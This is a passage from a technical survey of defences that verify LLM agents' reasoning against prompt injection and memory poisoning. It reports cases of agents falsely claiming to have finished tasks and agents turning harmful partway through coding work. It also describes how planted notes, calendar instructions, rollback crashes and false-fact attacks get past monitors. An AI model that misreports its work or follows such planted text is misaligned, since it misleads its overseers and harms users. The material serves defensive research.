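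Solvers suit tasks with written rules and definite values, such as spending limits, refunds, tax and access permissions. Companies can already buy such checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon offers Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models.

Logic solvers are a poor fit for steps like "this email seems urgent" or "the reviews suggest that B is reliable". The evidence may make these likely but doesn't entail them, so a solver will classify them as undetermined. More broadly, *Lean4Agent* (2026) points out that most earlier work on formal proof concerns fields with precise specifications, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on opaque model calls, information passed implicitly between steps, and the path the agent takes.

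Many tasks contain both kinds of step, and a developer can use a different checker for each. In the supplier example, a classifier or model judge could check what each page shows about price and certificates, and the solver could then make the comparison.

It is hard to say in general how much extra computation a formal check takes. Much of it probably comes from the language model, which may need several attempts to translate each step and its premises. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few measurements. Its trained models reason by writing programs for Z3, and used an average of 2.52 solver calls and about 12,700 tokens per attempt, down from 4.10 calls and 19,000 tokens. Without figures for an ordinary check on the same problems, we can't tell whether a formal check takes twice as much computation or, as is sometimes claimed, 100 to 1,000 times as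 much.

### Logs of what the agent has done

Some of an agent's premises are about its own past. Before ordering from B, the agent might find a note in its memory that it has already confirmed B's certificate with the issuer. If an attacker wrote the note, the agent may skip the confirmation. A solver wouldn't catch this, because the decision to skip the check follows logically from the note.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes a log to settle such claims. Whenever trusted code carries out a safety step, it adds an entry to the log. The agent's memory remains open to attack, but neither the agent nor the attacker can write to the log directly.

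Each entry records an action *a*, its subject *x*, the step number *s* and the authentication code *p* of the previous entry. The code for entry *i* is

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key *k*. The symbol ‖ joins the fields. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code. Because each entry includes the previous code, changing an old entry also breaks the chain.

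When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, a program checks that the chain is intact and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If either check fails, the program runs the step. Otherwise, the agent may skip it. The program never reads the note in the agent's memory, so rewording the note makes no difference.

Rahman and Kim tested this in three scenarios, where an agent had to validate the source of a medical record, verify a claim before answering a question, or confirm a purchase with the user. They planted notes implying that the step was already done, some obvious and some reworded to avoid suspicious phrases, and ran each wording 20 times in each scenario. This table shows the results for the reworded notes with GPT-4o.

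| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 100% |
| Signatures on notes | 99% | 100% |
| Always run the safety step | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 100% |

Signatures failed because the attacker was assumed to control a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the false notes carried valid signatures. The log also stopped every attack on the two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the 300 reworded attacks per model succeeded, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at 1.3%.

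The perfect score mostly follows from the design, since the program runs the step whenever the log has no matching entry. Always running the step is just as secure and much simpler. The log is worthwhile only when repeating a step would use a lot of resources or annoy the user, such as by asking them to confirm the same purchase twice. Looking up an entry in a log of 1,000 took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini.

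Rahman and Kim also attacked the log directly. They forged an entry without the key, relied on a real entry for a different subject, and planted a note that the source was exempt from validation. All three attacks failed. A simpler version, which checked only whether the step had ever run, let the first two through, so the chain and the subject field are both necessary.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't access the trusted code or the secret key. It also covers only the decisions that a developer has connected to the log, so if a false note persuades the agent to take some other harmful action, the log won't stop it. Old entries are also a problem because they permit skips indefinitely unless the developer sets an expiry date.

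Even a fresh entry shows only that a step ran, because the entries have no field for the result. The agent could contact the issuer, learn that B's certificate is invalid, and still have a log entry that lets it skip the next check. A developer could add the result to each entry, which would let a verifier compare the agent's later claims with what the tool returned. But the log still couldn't show whether the issuer's answer was true, because the log records only what happened inside the agent's system.

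## When to run the check and what to do when it fails

A verifier may reject a bad step too late to prevent harm, for example after the agent has paid the wrong supplier. A developer therefore has to decide when the agent must wait for a verdict, and what the system should do if the verifier rejects a step.

### Four times to check

| When the check runs | What can happen before the verdict | Number of checks |
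|---|---|---|
| At every step | Very little, if each action waits for its check | One per step |
| Before consequential actions | Wasted work, and harm from actions wrongly classed as minor | One per consequential action |
| Before memory writes | Anything the agent does in the current run | One per write |
| After the run | Anything the agent has permission to do | One |

Checking every step stops an error before later steps build on it, but it is slow. Many tasks contain only a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, emails and deletions, and a developer can check just those. The developer must classify actions carefully, because even opening a web page can send private data to an attacker's server through the address. The check should also cover all the steps that led to the action, because an email to the right person may contain files that the agent had no reason to open.

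Memory needs its own check because a false note can affect later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that filtering the current prompt can't undo a write the agent has already made. Agents also save things without being asked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes agents that condense their history into memory when a session ends, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill. A check that covers only explicit "remember this" commands would miss both.

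According to *MemPoison* (2026), a check run before a note is saved to memory has access only to the proposed note, the channel it came from and the current state of the memory. A note that B has no certificate may seem trivial until the agent relies on it to spend money. The agent should therefore check important notes again before acting on them.

A check after the run can't prevent the agent's actions, but it doesn't delay the task and can use all the evidence from the run. It suits work that a person will review anyway, such as a draft report. It can also find errors that can still be undone, such as false notes that can be deleted or an order that the company still has time to cancel.

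Checking more often doesn't always help. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents used a verifier to compare alternative actions. When the verifier ran only as the agent was finishing a task (4% of steps), the agents solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the usual cost. When it ran every five steps (21% of steps), they solved 75.0%. The difference is small, and the test measured solved tasks rather than attacks, but the result suggests that developers should choose when to check, not just how often.

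### The cost for a 30-step task

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, with consequential actions at steps 10, 20 and 30 and one memory write at the end. Each step takes five seconds and adds 1,000 tokens of text, and the agent rereads all the text so far at every step. Without any checks, it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens

and takes 150 seconds. Suppose also that each check is a single model call that reads the same text as the agent and takes two seconds.

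| When the check runs | Extra calls | Extra tokens read | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 30 | 465,000 (100%) | 60 seconds (40%) |
| Before the three consequential actions | 3 | 60,000 (13%) | 6 seconds (4%) |
| Before the memory write | 1 | 30,000 (6%) | 2 seconds (1%) |
| After the run | 1 | 30,000 (6%) | None during the task |

The amount of computation depends on the check's design. If each consequential action rests on six steps and the verifier checks them separately, three calls become 18, although they can run in parallel and add little delay. A verifier that reads only a step's premises instead of the whole history needs far fewer tokens. Extra checks create more chances for a false alarm.

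Sometimes a check isn't worth running at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for memories, but the same arithmetic applies to any premise. Let θ be the loss from acting on a false premise and κ the cost of not acting. Let p₊ be the probability that a premise is false after the verifier has passed it, and p₋ the probability that it is false after the verifier has flagged it. The verdict can change the best decision only if

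κ / p₋ < θ < κ / p₊

Below this range, the agent should act even after a warning, because so little is at stake. Above it, the agent should hold back even after a pass, because the verifier isn't reliable enough.

For example, suppose 10% of premises are false, and the verifier flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 premises, it passes 820, of which 10 are false, and flags 180, of which 90 are false. The probability that a premise is false is therefore about 1.2% if it passes (p₊) and 50% if it is flagged (p₋). If asking an employee instead of acting costs 20 euros, the check is useful only when acting on a false premise would lose between 40 and 1,640 euros. The 700-euro overpayment in the supplier example falls within this range. An order that could lose more than 1,640 euros should go to the employee even if the premise passes. In practice these probabilities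 are hard to estimate, especially when an attacker can change them.

### Responses to a failed check

The right response depends on why the step failed.

| Response | When it is suitable | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The action is clearly wrong, or stopping costs little | The agent concludes that it should order from B but tries to order from A |
| Ask for evidence | The step may be right but cites nothing | The agent must quote the line showing that B has no certificate |
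| Observe again | The observation may be outdated or incomplete | The agent reopens B's page |
| Rerun without the suspect text | The system can identify text that the task doesn't need | The agent chooses again without A's rule about old certificates |
| Roll back | The agent has already changed files or memory | The system deletes a saved note that B has no certificate |
| Ask a person | The possible loss is large, or the available sources conflict | An employee asks the issuer about B's certificate |

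Observing again doesn't help if the source makes a false claim. A's page will make the same claim about B the second time, so the agent should consult the certificate issuer's register instead. When the system asks a person, it should show them the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, which may repeat the false claim. The system can also repair the faulty step and audit the result, as SAVeR does.

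*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back an agent by removing turns from its prompt doesn't undo a file change or an outgoing request. A complete rollback must also undo memory writes and remove the abandoned turns from the saved history, or the agent may load them again. The server that runs the model can also retain traces of those turns, because it stores intermediate results for text it has processed. In 25 of 63 audited cases, results left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision even though the text was gone.

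An attacker can exploit the rollback. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a malicious payee controls one of the agent's tools and triggers a crash just after the agent has paid. The system restores the state from before the payment, so the agent pays again. The model writes a new reference number, so the bank accepts the second payment as separate. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveys guarantees that an action takes effect only once.

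ACRFence's remedy is to log effects that can't be undone and consult the log after a restore. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this works only if someone has identified which effects those are. It is usually better to hold outgoing actions in a queue until the check has passed.

### Asking the agent to reconsider

The simplest response is to tell the agent to think again, but if it does so in the same context, it rereads the planted text and its own argument for the wrong conclusion. In Case 2, A's rule about old certificates would still be in the context, and the agent's earlier reasoning might make the rule look like an established part of the task.

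Even so, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, found that compulsory reconsideration worked very well on 31 maths problems. Their agents used tools such as calculators, and a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. They compared four policies:

- The agent receives no instruction to check.
- The agent must reconsider its answer in the same context before submitting it.
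- The agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. The copy receives the problem and the result but not the agent's reasoning.
- The agent may check a result with a different mathematical operation, such as substituting a solution back into the equation.

The agent received a corrupted result in 221 of the 248 trials assigned one. In the other 27, it never called the relevant tool. This table shows the share of correct final answers in the 220 trials that could be graded.

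| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional different method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

The optional verifiers helped little, mainly because the agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the other verifier in 19 of 55. When they used either one, the final answer was right in all but one trial, although they may have done so mostly when the error was already easy to spot. The software should therefore decide when a check runs, especially under attack, since planted text could persuade an agent to skip the check.

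The perfect score for reconsideration doesn't show that it works against planted text. The hidden program corrupted at most one tool call per trial, so an agent could get the true value by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 reconsideration trials. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools. In contrast, a false web page is usually still false when the agent reloads it, and an agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether B's certificate is valid.

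Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also tried restarting the whole problem once the agent explicitly detected the corruption. They made 85 attempts and could grade 81, all of which reached the right answer. Restarting had the same advantage that the corruption was temporary, and the problems were short, so little work was lost. Restarting a 30-step task could waste a lot of work and repeat actions the agent has already taken.

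The test was small, with fewer than 30 trials for each combination of model and policy, and both models came from Anthropic. Even the 28 correct answers out of 28 are compatible with a true rate of about 88%. The improvement from reconsideration was statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet. The result is a good reason to make checks compulsory, but it is little evidence of which kind of check is best.

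Three larger systems combine checks with responses. None of them mainly tests whether the agent's observations support its reasoning, but a developer could add such a test to any of them.

### SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, run cheap checks on every tool call and expensive ones only when the cheap ones leave doubt. Their system, SafeHarness, checks a call in up to three stages:

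1. Fixed rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the tool and its arguments. The system normally allows calls that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or more.
2. For scores in between, a language model judges whether the call is safe, unsafe or uncertain.
3. If the judge is uncertain, a second prompt asks the model whether the user's intent or an injection probably caused the call.

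If the third stage diagnoses an injection, the system restores its last checkpoint (it saves one every three steps) and takes away the agent's riskiest tools. The agent can regain them after five safe actions in a row. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule or triggered a warning, the system sends every call at least as far as the judge.

SafeHarness mainly tests whether an action is safe. Its third stage assesses causal influence, but relies on a model's judgement instead of an experiment. SafeHarness also can't properly test whether the agent's reasoning follows from its observations, because the judge receives at most 500 characters of task context and the third stage at most 1,000.

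Lin, Liu and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. With a standard agent loop and the model's non-thinking mode, it reduced attack success from 49.2% to 26.4%. A safety policy in the prompt, which needs no extra calls, reduced attack success to 38.7%. Attacks that planted false conversation history were harder to stop. Against an agent that also saves skills in memory, they still succeeded 54% of the time.

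GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the judge that scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect shared blind spots. The tools were simulated, and Lin, Liu and colleagues don't report the added delay. SafeHarness blocked 174 actions in the 200 tasks when there was no attack, but many of those tasks are requests that an agent should refuse, so this isn't a count of false alarms.

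### AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests causal influence by experiment. Whenever a tool returns new text, the system saves the agent's state and reruns the next decision without carrying out any action. In one rerun, it replaces the user's request with a question about whether the new text contains attempts to control the agent. The model must quote any such passages and propose the action they call for. The system then cuts those passages and repeats the decision with the user's original request.

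The main score for a proposed action *a* is

S = p(a | original text) − p(a | cleaned text)

where p is the share of reruns in which the agent proposes exactly that action, and the user's request stays the same. With one rerun of each kind, S is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it survives. A second score shows whether cleaning also removes the action the planted text called for. If both scores are positive, the system raises an alarm. Two further tests look for influence that builds up over several steps or shows only later.

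In one test, the user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains instructions to forward the user's unread email to a stranger. The agent first proposes to look up a contact and create the event. It still proposes both actions when given the cleaned text, so they go ahead. It then proposes to read the unread email, but no longer does so when given the cleaned text. AgentSentry blocks that action, and the agent finishes the task from the cleaned text.

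None of the 949 attacks on each of three models succeeded, and the system wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of clean tasks. On 560 office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% with the full system, which continues from the cleaned text, but only 55.4% when the system stopped at every alarm. Both versions blocked all the attacks.

On clean tasks, the reruns raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0. The system was also less reliable on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Some of these attacks had the agent collect too much data early on and then send it to an authorised recipient. The test for gradual influence reduced the number of successful attacks of this kind from 43 to 7 out of 48.

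B's price ought to influence the order, so influence alone isn't evidence of corruption. AgentSentry therefore removes only text meant to control the agent, which means it can miss false facts. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed attacks against AgentSentry itself, 2 of 19 working attacks got through, and both presented a false recipient as ordinary data. A's false claim that B had lost its certificate would probably get through too.

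A verifier with provenance labels could help close this gap by rerunning the decision without A's remarks about B, even though those remarks contain no command. If the agent then chose B, that would show that its original choice had depended on a source with no authority over B's certificate.

### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's plans agree with the user's intent. A model first derives limits from the user's request alone, such as allowing payments to merchants but not to private individuals. A second model rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency. The agent then drafts several plans in a sandbox, and a verifier checks each plan before the agent carries it out. If a plan fails the check, the agent tries another.

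The verifier checks whether a plan respects the limits and whether it is a necessary step towards the user's goal. The paper calls the second test "entailment", but that test compares the plan with the user's request, not with the agent's observations.

The main experiment used 959 attacks by malicious tool providers, such as false error messages that send the agent to a harmful tool. VIGIL reduced attack success from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini-2.5-pro. Without its verifier, VIGIL only reduced the Qwen3-max rate to 45.1%. VIGIL did worst against tools that advertised themselves as better than the alternatives, which still succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini. These attacks are the closest to reasoning corruption because they give the agent a bad reason to choose a tool that seems to fit its task.

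The agent could stay safe and still fail to finish its work. With Qwen3-max, it completed only 27.5% of tasks under attack, up from 16.0% without a defence. With Gemini, its success rate on clean tasks fell from 65.3% to 40.8% when the defence was added. Drafting and checking several plans can also take a lot of computation, and limits fixed at the start may not suit a task whose goals depend on what the agent reads.

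To reject an order from supplier A, the verifier would need the suppliers' pages as well as the company's request. VIGIL already holds each plan until the verifier approves it, so an auxiliary verifier could compare the agent's reasons with those pages before the agent placed the order.

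## Testing a verifier and setting its threshold

Before relying on a verifier, a developer needs to know whether it catches corrupted reasoning that simpler checks miss and how often it interrupts good work. Published results rarely show both. Many tests include no attacker, and SAVeR used its own auditor to score its repairs.

### Matched runs of the same task

The developer can best start by running the same task twice, once clean and once corrupted. In the supplier example, the agent reads three honest pages in the clean run, and the corrupted run uses the same pages with planted text added to A's page. Nothing else differs, so if the verifier flags far more steps in the corrupted run, the planted text is the likely reason. Agents vary from run to run, so the developer should repeat each version several times.

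It also helps to add a version in which the issuer really has withdrawn B's certificate and its register shows this. The agent should then order from A, as it does in the corrupted run. A checker that receives only the action cannot tell these two runs apart. A good verifier can, because the evidence supports ordering from A only in the run where the register shows the withdrawal.

The corruption used in a test should lead to an action that the agent's other controls permit. If the planted text makes the agent pay a stranger, a list of approved payees would block the payment even without the verifier, so catching this corruption wouldn't show that the verifier adds protection.

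Each corrupted run needs a label for its first unsupported step. In Case 1 this is step 4, where the agent writes that B has no certificate. If the verifier flags step 2 instead, it has made a mistake, but a test that only counts flagged runs would score it as a success. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that turn to harmful actions partway through a task. One monitor, which searched for 847 fixed patterns, flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but on average its first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The alarm came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it in only 23% of the runs it flagged, about the same rate as for alarms placed at random steps. For a language model acting as judge, the figure was 89%.

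Some runs should contain honest errors with no attacker. An agent can overlook B's certificate on its own, and the verifier should flag the claim either way. The developer should still score these runs separately, because the verifier may be better or worse at catching ordinary errors than planted ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. When each method was limited to flagging 10% of runs, a simple trained classifier found 72% of the false claims, and the strongest model judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

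The clean runs used to measure false alarms should be ordinary sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false alarm rate was first measured on sessions where someone had poisoned the agent's memory but the attack had failed. In a follow-up with 4,160 ordinary sessions, the rate was about 41%. The detector was in effect flagging every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending an email.

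### Baselines for comparison

A verifier's recall means little without a comparison, because a simpler check might catch the same cases. The developer should run at least three alternatives on the same data: an action policy alone, a model judge that sees only the proposed action, and the two combined.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, with and without the verifier | Whether the verifier catches anything that fixed rules miss |
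| Action-only judge against the verifier | Whether the reasoning and evidence help, beyond the benefit of a second model |
| Policy and action-only judge together, with and without the verifier | What the verifier adds to a system that is simpler to build |

Suppose there are 100 corrupted runs. The policy and the action-only judge together catch 32, and the verifier alone catches 60, including 25 of those 32. Adding the verifier therefore catches 35 more runs, for a total of 67. The verifier also adds false alarms, so the developer should adjust the thresholds until the systems with and without it interrupt the same share of clean runs. Otherwise, the system with the verifier may look better only because it raises more alarms.

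It would be useful to also test a judge that receives the action and the evidence but not the agent's reasoning. If this judge does as well as the verifier, the benefit comes from looking at the evidence again, and checking the written steps adds nothing.

The test should also record corrupted reasoning and actual harm separately. In an example from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was writing a database migration when its commands began to echo a planted instruction. A model judge labelled the run compromised, but a program that looked for concrete effects found no malicious code, altered credentials or leaked files. Both verdicts could be right, because an attack can affect an agent's reasoning and still fail.

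### Existing datasets

No dataset examined here meets all of these conditions. The 90 cases built by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues come closest. Each case has clean and attacked runs of the same task, and the corrupted tool calls usually look permitted. The two action-checking defences that the researchers examined closely blocked at most 9.7% of these calls.

The cases have no labels for the first unsupported step. A model labelled how the agent responded to the planted text, for instance by following or resisting it, but each label covers a whole run. Labelling by hand which steps are supported may also be difficult. When two annotators checked whether the user's request in each of 111 draft cases settled the decision or named the record that did, they agreed on only 84.7% of the drafts.

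*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels each of the 71,024 steps in 12,536 runs written by a language model. The labels show where the planted text enters and which actions serve the attacker, but not which claims lack support. The dataset includes 1,500 runs in which the agent resists an attack and 1,500 harmless runs that look suspicious, both of which are useful for measuring false alarms.

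One of the dataset's attack types is called "reasoning corruption", but in about half of those runs a hijacked action names an outside recipient, which an action policy could catch. The data also contain an accidental shortcut. A program that only matched each run's fictional user and contacts with those in the training data classified 86% of test runs correctly, compared with 56% for always giving the most common answer. Developers should replace the names before using the dataset.

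| Condition | Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' cases | StepShield | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched clean and corrupted runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label for the first bad step | No | Yes, for harmful actions | Yes, for actions that serve the attacker |
| Corrupted action looks permitted | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Labelled honest errors | No | No | No |

StepShield has no planted text, since its agents turn harmful on their own. Separate datasets cover honest errors. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe one, Who&When, in which experts marked the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs. The best automated method found the step containing that mistake only 14.2% of the time.

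A developer could fill the main gap by adding step labels to the 90 cases. Experts took about 85 hours to label Who&When, or 28 minutes per run, so labelling one corrupted run per case would take roughly 42 hours at that pace. Leaving the job to a model would be risky. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a model review their labels, it disagreed with the labels on 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless but suspicious-looking runs, typically because it classed them as attacks.

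### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three rates describe a verifier's performance:

- Recall is the share of corrupted steps that it flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clean steps that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on how common corruption is, but precision does. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false alarm rate and *b* is the share of steps that are corrupted, then

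precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps, of which 100 are corrupted. A verifier with 80% recall and a 4% false alarm rate, similar to the rates reported for AlignmentCheck, would flag 80 corrupted steps and 3,996 clean ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

| | 4% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted steps flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
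| Clean steps flagged | 3,996 of 99,900 | About 100 of 99,900 |
| Precision | About 2% | About 44% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 30 clean steps | About 71% | About 3% |

The last row assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰. Real errors tend to cluster, because one oddly formatted page can cause false alarms at several steps. For the same f, the false alarms then fall in fewer runs. The share of clean tasks with at least one flag is therefore worth measuring directly, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does for detectors of planted instructions.

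Published precision figures are often much too high because test sets contain so many bad cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of at least 97% when 87% of the runs were failures. It estimates that with the same detector and a 10% false alarm rate, precision would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did.

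### Choosing the threshold

Most verifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how low it must be before the verifier flags a step. Lowering this threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the verifier miss more corruption. The table above kept recall at 80% to show the effect of the false alarm rate alone. If reducing that rate to 0.1% also reduced recall to 40%, precision would be about 29%.

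*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends starting from the number of alarms that staff can handle. If an employee can review 200 alarms per 100,000 steps, the verifier with a 0.1% false alarm rate stays within that limit by raising about 180, while the one with a 4% rate raises more than 4,000. The developer can set this limit using only clean runs, with no examples of attacks.

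Setting a verifier's threshold accurately takes a lot of clean data. Even if the verifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent clean steps, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. One of the test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 339 clean tool outputs, so no false alarms there would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.9%.

The developer should choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another. Even then, the threshold may not transfer well to new data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same classifier of planted instructions five times with different random seeds, and the threshold that worked best on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, yet it flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related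 prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so this isn't an everyday false alarm rate, but an agent that works on security could see many similar texts.

A verifier can have different thresholds for different responses. A doubtful score could make the agent reopen a page, which takes little time, while only a very low score would block the action. Checking fewer steps also reduces false alarms. With a 4% false alarm rate per check, verifying only the three consequential actions in a 30-step task gives an 11.5% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 71% for checking every step.

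### A formal account of the two errors

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study the trade-off mathematically in *Verify to Amplify*. Their verifier judges each prefix of a reasoning trace, meaning the problem and all the steps up to a given point. It should accept the prefix if the latest step is valid, assuming the earlier ones are. Accepting a bad step is a soundness error, and rejecting a good one is a completeness error.

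The verifier learns from being told the right answer after each judgement. Balcan and colleagues work out the fewest mistakes that any deterministic method can guarantee if it may make at most *k* soundness errors. This number can fall sharply as *k* rises. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible traces is bad, and the verifier has no information about which. If *k* = 0, it may never accept a bad trace, so it has to reject each trace until someone confirms that it is good, which can mean 999 wrong rejections. If *k* = 1, it can accept every trace until someone points out the bad one, and it makes only one mistake in total.

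Whether one such error is tolerable depends on its cost. Balcan and colleagues also cover the case where a developer puts a price on each error and wants to minimise

γₛMₛ + γ꜀M꜀

where Mₛ and M꜀ are the numbers of soundness and completeness errors, and γₛ and γ꜀ are their costs. For the purchasing agent, accepting the false claim about B costs 700 euros, while an unnecessary question to an employee might cost 20. One soundness error is then as bad as 35 completeness errors. If the agent can merge malicious code, the ratio is far higher.

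Their main practical result is that a learned verifier can turn an unreliable generator of reasoning into a reliable one. The generator proposes a step and tries again if the verifier rejects it. A generator that gets each step right half the time would complete a ten-step task correctly only about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 attempts at each step, it would fail about once in 100,000 tasks.

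A learned verifier isn't perfect, so the theorem limits two kinds of failure separately. The system may produce a wrong trace, and the limit on this depends on the verifier's soundness errors. It may also give up and answer "I don't know", which depends on both kinds of error and on how often the problem is too hard for the generator. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The set of possible verifiers includes one that is always right.
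- The problem and the preceding steps are enough to judge each new step.
- A reliable source, such as a human expert, supplies correct labels during training.
- On most problems, the generator always has some minimum chance of producing a correct next step.
- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

An attacker can undermine the last two assumptions. Planted text may push the agent towards the same wrong step on every attempt, and the attacker can choose pages unlike any in the training data. The limits on how many mistakes a verifier makes while learning don't depend on either assumption, but they require someone to correct the verifier's mistakes as it makes them, which rarely happens after deployment.

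Balcan and colleagues also show that training a verifier only on recordings of a perfect verifier can be a mistake. When the learned verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may respond with something that never appears in the recordings. A verifier should therefore be tested in the live agent loop, so that the test includes the agent's reactions to its verdicts.

### Equal attack success rates with different guarantees

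Papers on agent security usually report the share of attacks that succeed, but a defence that keeps this share low may also stop the agent from doing its job. In tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, CaMeL let through 1.3% of attacks, but when there was no attack the agents completed only 13.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.3% without CaMeL.

The reason for a low attack success rate also matters, because a defence can achieve one by stopping harmless tasks as well. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two pairs of defences on 30 malicious and 20 harmless scenarios, with 12 kinds of attack. The first pair required a confirmation recorded by the platform before any risky action and restricted the arguments of each tool. The second pair was a warning in the prompt and a keyword filter. Attacks succeeded a third of the time without a defence and never with either pair, but the agent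 completed all 20 harmless tasks with the first pair and none with the second.

With the platform's confirmation check, the agent still proposed the malicious action in about half of the attacks, but the check stopped it every time because the agent couldn't write to the platform's records. The prompt warning depended on the model's own behaviour. The model still proposed the malicious tool in 23% of attacks, but mostly left the arguments empty, so nothing happened. A different model, or the same model under a more persuasive attack, might fill them in.

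When Yin moved both pairs to AgentDojo's banking tasks, 0.5% of attacks got past the confirmation and argument checks and 1.9% got past the warning and filter, against 4.3% with no defence. The difference between the two pairs is suggestive but not statistically significant on a two-sided test. The three attacks that got past the confirmation and argument checks all changed a password, which involves no recipient for the rules to check. On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, those checks did not significantly improve on having no defence. Yin built both the original test and the defences, so the zeros are best read as an illustration that defences can score the same while working differently.

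A verifier's reliability depends on what it bases its verdict on. A check against a protected log is reliable as long as nobody can tamper with the log. A model judge's verdict depends on how the model responds to the text it reads, so a judge that catches every attack in one test set may still miss attacks in the next.

Tests therefore need attackers who know the defence and can adapt to it. In Yin's experiments, the keyword filter alone let through 20% of a fixed set of attacks. When the attacker could rewrite failed attacks after each round, the cumulative share that got through reached 83% by the seventh. The confirmation check let none through in any round, but neither did the prompt warning, so surviving one adaptive attacker doesn't prove that a guarantee is structural. In tests of a verifier, the attacker should know what evidence the verifier reads and how it reaches a verdict, and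 the results should state how many attempts the attacker had. An obvious attack is to put a false claim in a source that the verifier accepts.

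## When the reasoning follows from a poisoned observation

A verifier accepts some premises from web pages, emails and files that an attacker can write. An attacker can therefore plant a premise that leads logically to a wrong conclusion, and the agent's reasoning will pass the check even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

Let P be the other premises, *q* the planted statement and *c* the conclusion the attacker wants. A perfect entailment check accepts *c* whenever

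P ∪ {q} ⊨ c

where ⊨ means "entails". The attacker only has to find a *q* that fills the gap between P and *c*. The supplier example shows how this works in practice.

| | What the agent concludes about B | What this rests on | Perfect entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | B has no certificate | Nothing, since B's page shows one | Fails |
| Case 2 | B's certificate does not count | A's rule about old certificates, and the 2024 date on B's page | Passes if the verifier admits A's rule |
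| Case 3 | B has lost its certificate | A's claim that the issuer withdrew it | Passes if the verifier admits A's claim |

In Case 1 the agent misstates a page, so comparing the claim with the page reveals the error. In the other two cases the agent reads the pages correctly and reasons well from them. A more accurate entailment check would not help in those cases, because the mistake is accepting A's text as a premise.

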